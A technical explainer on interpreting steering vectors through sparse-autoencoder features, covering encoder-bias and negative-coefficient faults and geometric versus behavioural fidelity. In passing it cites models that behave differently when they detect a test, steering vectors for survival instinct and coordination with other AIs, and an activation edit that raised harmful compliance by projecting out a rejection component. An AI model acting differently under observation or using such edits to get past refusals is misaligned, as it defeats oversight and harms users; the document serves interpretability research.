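# How explaining a steering vector in features can change what it does

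## Steering vectors, features and the two kinds of fidelity

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state, while the model runs, to change its behaviour without retraining it. A suitable vector can make a model refuse more often or flatter its user less. The vector is hard to interpret because it consists of a few thousand numbers, none of which means much alone.

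To find out what such a vector contains, researchers rewrite it as a sum of features, which are directions inside the model with short plain-English labels such as "medical disease terminology". The labelled sum serves as an explanation of the vector. But when researchers put the sum back into the model in place of the original, it often steers differently, or hardly at all. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) starts from that failure. It cites earlier results in which vectors for tasks such as translating English into Spanish worked much less well after the rewriting.

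### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, this vector encodes little more than the token at that position. After the last layer, a single matrix multiplication turns it into a score for every possible next token.

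In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, an activation is a list of 8,192 numbers. Layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, so anything a researcher adds at layer 40 stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it. An activation edit is any deliberate change to an activation.

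### Making a steering vector and applying it

The most common recipe is the difference in means. Researchers collect activations A⁺ on examples that show some trait and activations A⁻ on examples that don't, average each set, and subtract:

v = (1/|A⁺|) Σ a⁺ − (1/|A⁻|) Σ a⁻

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels, leaving the trait and anything else that differs between them. Matched pairs help reduce those other differences. Mayne and colleagues appended "(A)" to one copy of each multiple-choice question about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and "(B)" to the other. They shuffled which letter stood for the corrigible answer so that the vector would not just encode the difference between the two letters.

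Some other methods use a single pair of prompts, and others take the main axis of variation among many differences. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews several of them and chooses the difference in means as the simpler, well-supported option.

A worked case shows what the vector does once researchers have it. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a hundred requests that conflicted mildly with its trained values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model replied to 42 of them with a clarifying question and to the other 58 with some more substantive response. Jalal-Kamali split the requests in half and, on one half, subtracted the average layer-40 activation for the substantive responses from the average for the clarifying questions, recording each activation just before the reply began. He scaled the result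 to length 1. Then, on the other half, he added it at every token position with a strength α:

h ← h + αv

At steering strengths of −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12, clarifying questions made up 0, 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86% of replies. The median activation at that layer has length 12.1, so the strongest steering added a vector about as long as the activation itself. The replies stayed fluent even at those strengths.

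Researchers can also take a direction out. If u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, then the dot product h·u measures how much of that direction an activation holds, and the edit subtracts exactly that amount:

h ← h − (h·u)u

Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at all 80 layers, since a later layer could otherwise add it back. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 when the two halves swapped roles. As a control, removing a random direction changed the wording of most replies, but the counts barely changed, at 19 and 23.

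Adding the vector tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it tests whether the model was relying on the direction. When a substitute for v is added with a fixed α, it needs the right length as well as the right direction, or the steering will be too strong or too weak. Removal by projection depends only on the substitute's direction.

The effect depends on the strength α, so a comparison at only one strength is weak evidence. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured behaviour over a range of multipliers, fitted a line to the results and called its slope steerability. Mayne and colleagues also used steerability, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured behaviour as the model's score for the answer showing the trait minus its score for the other answer.

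The method is crude, but safety researchers get a lot of use out of it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a study of models that behave differently when they detect a test. By his account, ambitious reverse engineering contributed nothing to the study, and the researchers succeeded by taking a single pair of prompts and subtracting the activations on one from those on the other.

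The main reason to look inside a steering vector is that its name can be wrong. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) built an "unsafe" vector by subtracting activations on safe answers from activations on unsafe ones. Despite its name, the vector failed to make the model comply with harmful requests in three of four combinations of model and layer. When they broke the vector into parts, they found that some represented rejecting the request. In the middle of Qwen2.5-7B, the full vector raised the score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful compliance, from 0.018 to 0.057. With a rejection component projected out, the score was 0.352. The gains elsewhere were far smaller (the largest other score was 0.084), so the size of this effect isn't general, but it is a good reason to check which components a vector contains.

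### Sparse autoencoders and where labels come from

The usual tool for the inventory is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small separate network that researchers train on a very large number of activations from one place in the model. An encoder turns an activation a into a long list of coefficients, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation of a:

f(a) = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

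â = W_dec f(a) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets (biases), and σ is a function that sets most of the coefficients to zero. Training optimizes the SAE to make â close to a while using few non-zero coefficients. The columns of W_dec are directions in activation space called features, or latents in some papers, and together they make up the dictionary.

Mayne and colleagues used an SAE from an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 2B. It has 16,384 features, of which 173 are active on a typical token. The SAE is called "sparse" because it represents each activation with only a small share of its features, typically about 1%.

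In many designs σ also prevents negative coefficients, so a feature is either absent or present in some positive amount. This assumption is sensible for activations but much less natural for a steering vector, which is a difference between activations.

Training produces numbered columns, which researchers label afterwards. They nearly always start by searching a large body of text for the passages that activate a feature most and asking what those passages share. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They took the 20 fragments with the highest activations, showed five of them to GPT-4 with the activation on each token rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and asked for an explanation of when the feature fires. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to guess the activations on ten further fragments,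 half of them strongly activating and half random. The label scored higher when these guesses were more accurate.

A label obtained this way is a hypothesis about *when a feature is active*, but steering depends on what the feature does when someone adds it to the model's activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), for example, tracked a cluster of words that an unsteered model used in 75% of its replies to introspective prompts and 2.8% of its replies to control prompts. Pushing three related features up together put the words into 88.9% of the replies to both kinds of prompt. Pushing them down by the same amount turned replies of every kind into placeholder text, instead of ordinary text without the introspection.

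High label scores are also weaker evidence than they look. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which properly trained dictionaries scored 0.90 on automated labelling. Dictionaries with some parts frozen at random values, or kept close to them, scored 0.87.

### Writing the vector as features plus a remainder

A steering vector has the same number of entries as an activation, so a researcher can try to build it from the same dictionary:

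v = Dc + r

Here D is the dictionary, with one column per feature; c is the list of coefficients, most of them zero; Dc is the reconstructed vector; and r is the reconstruction error, meaning whatever the features leave out. The decoder's constant offset belongs to no feature, so on this accounting it falls into r as well. (Hiramatsu and colleagues dropped the offset from their own SAE, so that a reconstruction would consist of features and nothing else.)

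The equation holds for any choice of c. If every coefficient is zero, for example, then r = v. The equation alone therefore doesn't explain v, and any explanation depends on how c was chosen and how r affects the model when it runs.

It also separates three edits that papers and readers easily run together:

- the original edit, h + αv;
- the reconstructed edit, h + αDc, which uses every feature with a non-zero coefficient;
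- the edit that a reader has in mind after looking at a table of five or ten labelled features, which is h + αDc′, where c′ keeps the coefficients in the table and sets the rest to zero.

The gap between the last two can be large. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), it takes 48 of 16,384 features to reach half of the squared length of a vector for autonomous behaviour, and 315 to reach 95%, which is more labels than anyone would read. The gap is easy to measure. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measures it for ordinary activations by keeping only the K strongest features, decoding those, and comparing the variance they explain with the variance the full reconstruction explains.

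Short lists also call for caution because the layers downstream are not linear, so features' joint effect need not be the sum of their individual effects, even if every label correctly describes what its feature does alone. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested this by switching subsets of 16 active features on and off. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, adding up individual effects ranked unseen subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. But in a steering experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the correlation was only 0.587, and allowing for interactions between pairs of features raised it to 0.779. The subset tests also left everything outside the selected features in place, including the reconstruction error, whereas the reconstructed edit, h + αDc, drops r entirely.

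### Geometric and behavioural fidelity

There are two ways to ask whether Dc is a good stand-in for v, and they can give opposite answers.

Geometric fidelity concerns the vectors alone. The usual measures are the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and the relative squared error:

cosine = (v · Dc) / (|v| |Dc|)

relative squared error = |v − Dc|² / |v|² = |r|² / |v|²

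Squared error takes length into account, unlike the cosine. Papers on SAEs report a related measure, the fraction of variance unexplained. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) defines it as the squared error divided by the activation's squared distance from the average activation, so 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means no better than always guessing the average.

Such scores can hide large errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance in activations. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which the SAEs copy almost exactly. They leave unexplained 33% of the variance in the other directions, which carry the content. An SAE that scores very well on activations may therefore still reconstruct a steering vector poorly, because the vector may well lie mostly in those other directions.

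Behavioural fidelity is how closely the reconstruction Dc matches the original vector v in its effect on what the model does. If B is a measure of behaviour, such as the rate of clarifying questions, and E(w) is the change in B when w is added to the model, then behavioural fidelity can be measured by the ratio E(Dc)/E(v), with both effects taken on the same prompts and at the same strength. A ratio of 1 means the reconstruction has the same average effect on B, 0 means it has none, and a negative ratio means it changes B in the opposite direction. Comparing slopes over a range of strengths is safer than comparing effects at a single strength.

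SAE papers have their own behavioural test, which is easy to mistake for this one. It replaces ordinary activations with their reconstructions and checks how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives the standard formula, where CE is the prediction loss and the subscript "zero" refers to wiping the activation out altogether:

Recovered = 1 − (CE_recon − CE_original) / (CE_zero − CE_original)

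This tests the dictionary on general text without steering, so a dictionary can pass and still lose the effect of a particular vector. A higher score also doesn't always mean a closer match. *ScopeSAE* reports reconstructions with a loss 0.20 lower than that of the original activations, with 64 features active. The lower loss may be welcome in practice, but it shows that the reconstructions don't reproduce the effect of the original activations.

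A two-dimensional example shows how far apart geometry and behaviour can get. Let v = (3, 1), and suppose that the dictionary captures the first coordinate and misses the second, so that Dc = (3, 0) and r = (0, 1). The cosine is 9 / (√10 × 3), or about 0.95. The relative squared error is 1/10. Most people would call that a good reconstruction. Now write x and y for the two coordinates, and let the behaviour depend on them in various ways:

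| Behaviour measure | Effect of v = (3, 1) | Effect of Dc = (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 3 |
| y | 1 | 0 |
| x − 4y | −1 | 3 |

The reconstruction keeps the whole effect if only x matters, keeps none of it if only y matters, and steers the wrong way in the bottom row, even though the geometry is the same in every row. Conversely, a reconstruction of (0, 1) has a cosine of only 0.32 and a relative squared error of 0.9, but it reproduces the behaviour perfectly if only y matters.

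Nothing here depends on there being two dimensions. For a small push, the effect of v on the behaviour is roughly α(g·v), where g is the direction in activation space along which the behaviour measure rises fastest. Substituting v = Dc + r gives

α(g·v) = α(g·Dc) + α(g·r)

and the last term is what the reconstruction loses. The size of r matters only through its overlap with g. A little algebra gives the danger zone: r can hold the entire effect whenever |r|/|v| is at least as large as the cosine between v and g. With a relative squared error of 0.1, |r|/|v| is about 0.32, so any steering vector whose cosine with g is 0.32 or less could lose everything. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a cosine that low between a useful steering vector and g would not be surprising. (For large pushes the linear approximation breaks down, and only running the model will tell.)

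Real models show this split. Gurnee and colleagues made vectors for individual concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by recording the activation after "Tell me about" and the concept's name, then subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts. They approximated each vector with 16 directions from a dictionary that has one direction per word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary. The approximation was geometrically poor, with a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.25. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped one concept for another inside the model using either the approximation or the remainder, rescaled to equal size. The substituted concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the approximation but only 5% with the remainder, even though the remainder held about 93%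 of the variance.

The test somewhat favours the approximation, because the dictionary's directions come from measuring what makes the model say each word, and the test scores what the model says. The remainder might matter more for a behaviour less closely tied to naming things. So the result depends much more on the behaviour tested than on the geometry.

A dictionary trained for low squared error can also use many features to represent a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 features for the direction of highest variance at one site, although changing that direction had no effect on the model's output anywhere after the first token. An SAE whose training took the model's output into account used two features for the same direction.

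Suppose a developer steers a deployed model with v and publishes a list of labelled features to explain what v does. If somebody steers the model with Dc instead and gets a different result, it is unclear which of the two edits the list explains. The list was derived from v, but the labelled features add up to Dc at most, and the edit in the deployed model also includes r.

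## What goes wrong when a steering vector is fed to the autoencoder

The quickest way to get coefficients for a steering vector is to run it through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation and see which features fire. Mayne and colleagues did this with their corrigibility vector. The resulting list of features had very little to do with the vector, because most of it came from the encoder's own constants.

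They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and a dataset of 340 prompt pairs, 290 to make the vector and 50 to test how well it steers. One question is whether the model consents to a plan to make it less helpful to free-tier users. The vector steered best at layer 14, so they decomposed the vector from that layer with a layer-14 SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of SAEs. Google trained most of these SAEs on the base model, so the match was slightly imperfect even for the instruction-tuned model's ordinary activations.

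### A vector of zeros gets nearly the same explanation

The encoder computes σ(W_enc a + b_enc). If a is a vector of zeros, the first term vanishes, and any feature that still fires does so because of the bias b_enc. The correct decomposition of a zero vector has every coefficient at zero, so this makes a very cheap test of the encoder. Mayne and colleagues ran it and compared the five strongest features with the five strongest for the corrigibility vector:

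| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 | 5.98 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 | 0.40 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five (at most 10.74) | at least 11.90 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 | 0.61 |
| 15471 | not in top five (at most 11.35) | 11.84 | −0.49 or lower |

The last column, calculated by subtraction from the reported figures, is the informative one. Once a feature is above its firing threshold, its coefficient equals a dot product with the input plus the bias, so the difference is the steering vector's own contribution. By that measure, the vector changes feature 12695 more than any other feature in the table. But 12695 is listed third, behind two features whose coefficients come mostly from the bias (94% for one and 99% for the other).

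The encoder bias outweighs the steering vector's contribution because the vector is short. Mayne and colleagues measured the lengths of layer-14 activations over 200,000 tokens of ordinary text, and the corrigibility vector was shorter than all of them. Halving an input halves W_enc a but leaves b_enc unchanged, so for a short enough input the feature activations depend almost entirely on the bias.

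Vectors for other behaviors show the same problem as the corrigibility vector. An appendix reports the same test on vectors for sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Feature 4888 ranked first and feature 15603 second in every list. The value for 4888 ranged from 81.73 (hallucination) to 101.77 (refusal), and the encoder gives 89.06 for no vector at all. Anyone who took the lists at face value would conclude that refusal and sycophancy consist mostly of the same features.

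Some of the features listed are specific to the steering vector. Feature 4107 has a value of 28.95 for short-term reward, and feature 7655 has a value of 16.05 for refusal. Neither is in the zero vector's top five. But a reader can only tell which entries to take seriously by comparing the list with the zero vector's.

### Why making the vector longer does not fix this

Scaling a short steering vector up to the length of a normal activation before encoding it helps less than one would expect, because of what the autoencoder's bias is meant to do.

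Activations have a part that is there whatever the prompt. Write an activation as a = m + x, where m is this constant part and x is whatever the current text adds. Activations on random prompts turn out to be strongly negative along the direction that the encoder uses for feature 4888. If the encoder had no bias, the constant part would swamp everything else that this feature could respond to. Training therefore gave the feature a positive bias of 86.20, which roughly cancels the constant part and leaves an average reading near zero before the activation function. (By the formula, the bias should equal the zero vector's reading, which was 89.06. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but it is too small to affect the argument.)

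Subtracting one set of activations from another removes m. That is the whole attraction of the difference in means, and here it does harm, because the encoder goes on adding 86 to cancel something that is no longer there. Multiplying the vector by a number s gives a reading for any firing feature of

s(w·v) + b

where w is the feature's row in the encoder and b its bias. No value of s brings m back. On the figures in the table, stretching the corrigibility vector tenfold would push feature 4888 up to about 149, and the bias would still supply 60% of that. Feature 12695 would rise to at least 130, so the list would improve somewhat. A stretched vector is the right size and is still unlike any input that the SAE met in training.

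The encoder corrects for a known component that is missing from the steering vector. The usual description of this problem, that steering vectors are "out of distribution", is vaguer and suggests only that the input is unfamiliar.

### Coefficients that cannot go below zero

Even without the bias problem, the SAE's coefficients still could not be negative. This restriction, which Mayne and colleagues regard as the more fundamental fault, means that the SAE can represent features that the vector adds but not features that the vector removes.

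Of the features that fired on either the corrigible or the non-corrigible prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the non-corrigible ones. A natural description of the steering vector would give those features negative coefficients, but the encoder gives them 0.00, the same value it gives features unrelated to corrigibility.

A count like that could include many trivial differences, so in the appendix they kept only the 100 features with the largest average difference between the two sets of prompts. For the seven behaviours, between 44 (survival instinct) and 58 (corrigibility) of the 100 were negative. They call this an indication, not the true decomposition. Still, we should expect about half to be negative, because which set of prompts counts as "positive" is a matter of labelling, and swapping the two turns v into −v. An encoder that can't output negative coefficients will therefore show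 roughly half of the features for v and the other half for −v.

Conmy and Nanda, in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, had already run into this problem at Google DeepMind while studying the behaviour of an older model, GPT-2 XL. They made a steering vector by subtracting activations on "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from activations on "I talk about weddings constantly". They scored it by how often the steered model used wedding vocabulary and how much the steering damaged its predictions on ordinary text. They started with the ten strongest features on the positive sentence, and steering improved drastically when they also subtracted the three or five strongest features that were active only on the negative one. They could interpret the subtracted features but couldn't explain why subtracting them mattered so much.

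Besides omitting a negative coefficient, the encoder can replace it with a positive coefficient on another feature. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, feature 14004 fires strongly on non-corrigible prompts and not on corrigible ones, so the steering vector points away from it. Feature 3517 rarely fires on either kind of prompt, but it points in nearly the opposite direction to 14004 (their cosine similarity is −0.82). The steering vector therefore points towards 3517, and the encoder gives 3517 a positive coefficient and 14004 a coefficient of zero.

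The arithmetic is easy to follow with two axes. Let 14004 be (1, 0) and 3517 be (−0.82, 0.57), which gives the right cosine. Let the steering vector be exactly minus one unit of 14004, or (−1, 0), and leave out the bias. If the encoder measures features by dot products with these same directions, it gets −1 for 14004 and 0.82 for 3517. The activation function changes the −1 to 0. What is left is

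0.82 × (−0.82, 0.57) = (−0.67, 0.47)

The reconstructed vector is fairly close to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. But it also pushes the model by 0.47 along the second axis, where the original had no effect. The only label in the explanation is for a feature that rarely fired on the prompts used to produce the vector.

Pairs like this are common among features that fire often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) scored each feature by how closely some other feature points the opposite way in both the encoder and the decoder. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 out of 1. The pattern held in GPT-2 and Gemma and in two kinds of SAE. It also seems to come from the language model rather than an accident of training, because when they erased the directions that these features span and trained a new SAE on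 what was left, almost no frequently active features appeared. Features 14004 and 3517 are less exactly opposed than most of those pairs, and Mayne and colleagues don't report how often the two features fire on general text, so they may not be the same kind of pair.

Mayne and colleagues raise a complication in an appendix. If 14004 is already active, adding the vector turns it down. If the activation starts on the opposite side from 14004, the same addition turns 3517 up. Later layers might respond differently in the two cases, though the paper doesn't test this. If they do, no single list of features would be right for every prompt. 3517 is a false positive for the corrigibility prompts, where it rarely fires, but it could still be a fair description of what the vector does on other text.

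### From misleading lists to lost steering

The evidence so far concerns lists of features. The paper contains no experiment that adds a reconstructed vector to the model and measures the effect. Its steering tests all use original vectors and serve to choose the layer. Mayne and colleagues infer that these two faults made earlier reconstructions steer badly, and they word the claim as an inference.

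If the lists for seven behaviours have the same two features on top at nearly the same strengths, then the seven reconstructed vectors share a large component unrelated to any of the behaviours. They therefore seem unlikely to produce seven different effects of the right size. Weaker features further down the lists might preserve some of the differences, but finding out how much would require steering the model with the reconstructed vectors.

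The earlier results only partly fit this explanation. The English-to-Spanish failure comes from work by Kharlapenko and others on task vectors, which are steering vectors taken from prompts that demonstrate a task. Kharlapenko and colleagues attributed the failure to the SAE's reconstruction error. That error could come from the same fault, since an encoder whose output mostly reflects its own bias will also reconstruct badly. But the dictionary could equally lack the features needed to represent the vector, which no encoder could fix.

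The wedding experiment is harder to explain this way. For their full reconstruction, Conmy and Nanda put each sentence through the SAE separately and subtracted the two outputs, which is close to the order of operations that Mayne and colleagues later proposed as a remedy. The encoder received only real activations, and the subtraction allowed negative coefficients, so neither fault was present. The result still steered notably worse than the original at medium strengths, although slightly better at small and large ones. Some of the irrelevant features in that study came from padding. The two sentences differ in length, and the method padded the shorter one with spaces, so features for spaces appeared. Projecting two of these space features out of the original vector improved the steering.

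Another test is to drop the encoder and search the dictionary directly for a few features that add up to the vector, which removes the bias problem. *sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that this worked well for a refusal direction in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, where two features steered the model at least as well as the original vector, though the post acknowledges that it used 100 samples and an unusual method of getting the direction. For sycophancy in Gemma and Gemma 2, the same approach found no sparse combination that reproduced the steering. The bias therefore can't be the only cause of lost steering, though negative coefficients might still be a cause.

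Even a list with both faults corrected could point to the wrong features. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ranks features by their projection onto a learned vector, a method the bias does not affect, and finds features for function words and delimiters at the top. It cautions that the features most responsive to the vector need not be those that most influence the output.

 The two faults are still enough to make a directly encoded feature list untrustworthy, however the reconstructed vector happens to steer.

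### Newer models and other kinds of autoencoder

Nobody appears to have published the zero-vector test on a newer model, even though it takes only one pass through an encoder. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) repeats both faults as known obstacles, relying on the original paper.

The closest newer experiment is in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). It decomposes a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that separates questions the model declines, usually by citing its knowledge cutoff, from questions it answers wrongly. The direction comes from a trained classifier instead of a subtraction. The SAE comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release covering seven Qwen models, and keeps 50 of its 32,768 features active. The study scales the direction up to the length of a typical activation before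 encoding it because "the encoder is scale-sensitive".

The study then ranks features by direct encoding, by how well their decoder directions line up with the refusal direction, and by how differently they fire on declined and wrongly answered questions. Only feature 2191 is in the top eight of all three rankings. In a causal test, pushing activations along it changed the next token to a typical refusal opening, such as "As", on all 30 questions that the model had been answering wrongly. A feature for apologies is in the top twenty of all three rankings, but pushing along it produced no "Sorry" or "Oops" openings in 60 replies.

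The three rankings could disagree for reasons other than the encoder bias, since they measure different things and the SAE explains only half the variance of these activations. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence about the bias, but it does show the value of checking a directly encoded list against something else.

Whether the two faults carry over to other designs is partly a matter of algebra. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that three standard activation functions all rule out negative coefficients: ReLU, which zeroes anything negative; JumpReLU, which zeroes anything under a threshold and is the kind in Gemma Scope; and TopK, which keeps the k largest entries. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries furthest from zero, along with their signs. In one of their examples, a single feature goes positive for "man" and negative for "woman". All four designs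 still have an encoder bias, so each returns something for a vector of zeros unless its bias happens to be small:

| Activation function | What a vector of zeros produces | Negative coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every positive entry of the bias | no |
| JumpReLU | entries of the bias above their thresholds | no |
| TopK | the k largest entries of the bias, where positive | no |
| AbsTopK | the k entries of the bias furthest from zero | yes |

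Allowing negative coefficients should also help with false positives. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reports that opposite pairs of features disappear from SAEs that use AbsTopK, and explains why for the case of a single quantity. The best non-negative SAE uses one feature for the quantity if it is rarely present, but needs two features pointing in opposite directions if it is present most of the time. An SAE with signed coefficients needs only one.

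Studies disagree about whether AbsTopK reconstructs activations less accurately than other types of autoencoder. Zhu and colleagues found that it had lower reconstruction error than TopK or JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity, in tests that included Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that it reconstructed real language and vision activations worse than TopK but gave more stable dictionaries, and suggests that differences in training might explain the conflict. Both studies measured how well ordinary activations were reconstructed, so they don't settle which type would explain a steering vector better.

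Some SAEs handle the constant part of activations differently. The one in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of steering in vision models, subtracts a vector b_pre before encoding, and training starts b_pre at the average activation. Multiplying out the encoder gives

W_enc(x − b_pre) = W_enc x − W_enc b_pre

and the last term is a bias by another name. A short steering vector put through this encoder gets roughly the code for minus the average activation. But here the repair looks easy, at least on paper. The constant part has already cancelled out of a steering vector, so one can skip the subtraction and encode W_enc v directly.

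Hiramatsu and colleagues go further by changing the SAE's training data. They match each activation from the positive examples with its nearest neighbour among the negative ones, subtract, and train a small SAE on the differences. The encoder still has a bias, but training fits it to differences, so it no longer has to cancel a component that subtraction removes. Coefficients still can't be negative, but if the positive examples consistently have less of something, the SAE can learn a feature for that decrease and give it a positive coefficient. This requires a new dictionary for every dataset, and its features don't come with labels. Hiramatsu and colleagues label them by steering the model with each feature and asking a language model to describe what changed.

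## Other ways to find the feature coefficients

Both faults in direct encoding come from the encoder. Its bias outweighs a short vector, and its activation function discards negative coefficients. The dictionary may be fine, so researchers can keep the labelled features and find the coefficients another way. They can encode the examples used to make the vector and take the difference between their coefficients, or they can drop the encoder and search the dictionary for features that add up to the vector.

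### Encoding first and subtracting afterwards

Mayne and colleagues end their paper by proposing to encode each activation separately with the SAE and then subtract the coefficients, instead of subtracting the activations first. That way, the encoder receives only ordinary activations.

Write z for the coefficients that the encoder gives to an activation a, and e for whatever the SAE fails to reproduce:

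a = Dz + b_dec + e

Averaging this over the examples with the trait (+), doing the same for the examples without it (−), and subtracting gives

v = D(z̄⁺ − z̄⁻) + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

where a bar marks an average. The decoder's offset b_dec is the same in both averages, so it cancels. In the notation v = Dc + r, the coefficients are c = z̄⁺ − z̄⁻ and the reconstruction error is r = ē⁺ − ē⁻.

Each coefficient is now a difference between two averages, so it is negative when a feature fires more strongly without the trait. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) decomposed a refusal vector this way in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. In one decomposition, the third-largest coefficient was −0.79, for a feature that fires at the end of harmless instructions.

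The encoder's bias mostly cancels too. If a feature fires on every example in both sets, its coefficient is (w·ā⁺ + b) − (w·ā⁻ + b) = w·v. If it never fires, its coefficient is zero, however closely its direction aligns with v. Feature 3517, the false positive in the corrigibility vector, rarely fires on that vector's prompts, so its coefficient would be near zero. The nearly opposite feature 14004, which fires on the non-corrigible prompts, would get a negative coefficient.

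The drawback is that the SAE now makes an error on each set of examples. Mayne and colleagues mention this limitation, which could be severe because v is small next to the activations it comes from. Suppose the activations have length 100, the vector has length 10, and each average error has length 5. The relative squared error on either set is only 0.25%, so the SAE looks nearly perfect. But if the two average errors are at right angles, r has a length of about 7, and the relative squared error for the steering vector is 50%. If the two average errors are identical, r is zero. The size of r depends on how much the SAE's average errors differ between the two sets, which ordinary reconstruction scores don't measure.

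Averaging over more examples shrinks errors that vary at random from prompt to prompt, but not errors that come with the trait itself. If the dictionary has no feature for some part of the trait, that part appears in e on every positive example and so ends up in r.

The method also needs the original examples, so it can't explain a vector if they aren't available. The coefficients have to come from the same tokens as the vector. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) builds steering vectors from differences like these and averages the coefficients over all the tokens in each example, so the resulting coefficients would not decompose a vector that came from the answer token alone.

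The resulting list is usually long because each activation uses few features but different prompts use different ones, and the average includes them all. To shorten it, the SAE-CAA baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) keeps a fixed number of the most positive and most negative coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Kissane and colleagues rescale every feature direction to length 1 so that the coefficients are comparable, then keep the k features whose coefficients are furthest from zero. They refit those k coefficients by least squares to approximate the original vector. Refitting lowers the error, but a refitted coefficient partly makes up for the missing features, so it no longer measures how much more strongly that feature fires on one set of examples than on the other.

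### A single feature for anger

Conmy and Nanda tried the approach on GPT-2 XL before Mayne and colleagues proposed it. Conmy and Nanda's SAEs had 131,072 features, with about 60 active per token. They didn't consider these SAEs especially good, since most of the features never fired.

They judged each steering method by two measures. The first is the share of the steered model's outputs that contain a word from a fixed list, such as words related to anger. The second is the steered model's average next-token loss on existing, ordinary text, counted only at positions after the edit. This loss rises if the edit damages the model. They didn't measure loss on the steered model's own output, because a broken model that confidently repeats one token would have a low loss there.

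Any vector can score highly on the word list if the strength is high enough, so neither measure means much alone. Conmy and Nanda varied the strength and plotted one measure against the other. A method counts as better if it produces more of the target words while doing the same damage.

The anger vector came from earlier work on steering. It is the activation on "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm", taken just before layer 20, and it is added on prompts that begin "I think you're". On the second half of the word "Anger", the strongest feature made up 16% of the sum of all the coefficients. Its top examples and its direct effect on the output words both showed that it was an anger feature. Adding this feature alone produced more angry words at a given loss than adding the whole vector. The outputs had the most angry words at a coefficient of 820, just over 30 times the feature's value on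 the original prompt, and the samples were still coherent.

This clearly succeeds as a way of steering, but it is harder to assess as an explanation of the original vector. If a single component steers better than the whole vector, the other components were useless or harmful by these measures, and the label "anger" doesn't describe what they did. The word list is also crude, since it counted "idiot" as angry but missed a reply that called the listener a fool and a child.

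### Weddings

The wedding vector was much less tidy. It comes from two whole sentences, "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation, so it is really a row of vectors, one for each token position. These were the largest positive contributions that Conmy and Nanda found, after allowing for cancellation from the negative sentence:

| Position in the positive sentence | Features and their lengths |
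|---|---|
| "talk" | the word "talk", 56 |
| "about" | the word "about", 43 |
| "weddings" | "wedding(s)", 63; a second "wedding(s)" feature, 37; plurals, 25; one with no clear meaning, 23; the end of the word "Weddings", 14; text after "talking about", 9.5 |
| "constantly" | the word "constantly", 31; similar adverbs, 18; "-ly", 14; text after "talking about", 13 |
| padding space | spaces, 64 and 20; text after "talking" or "speaking", 9.8 |

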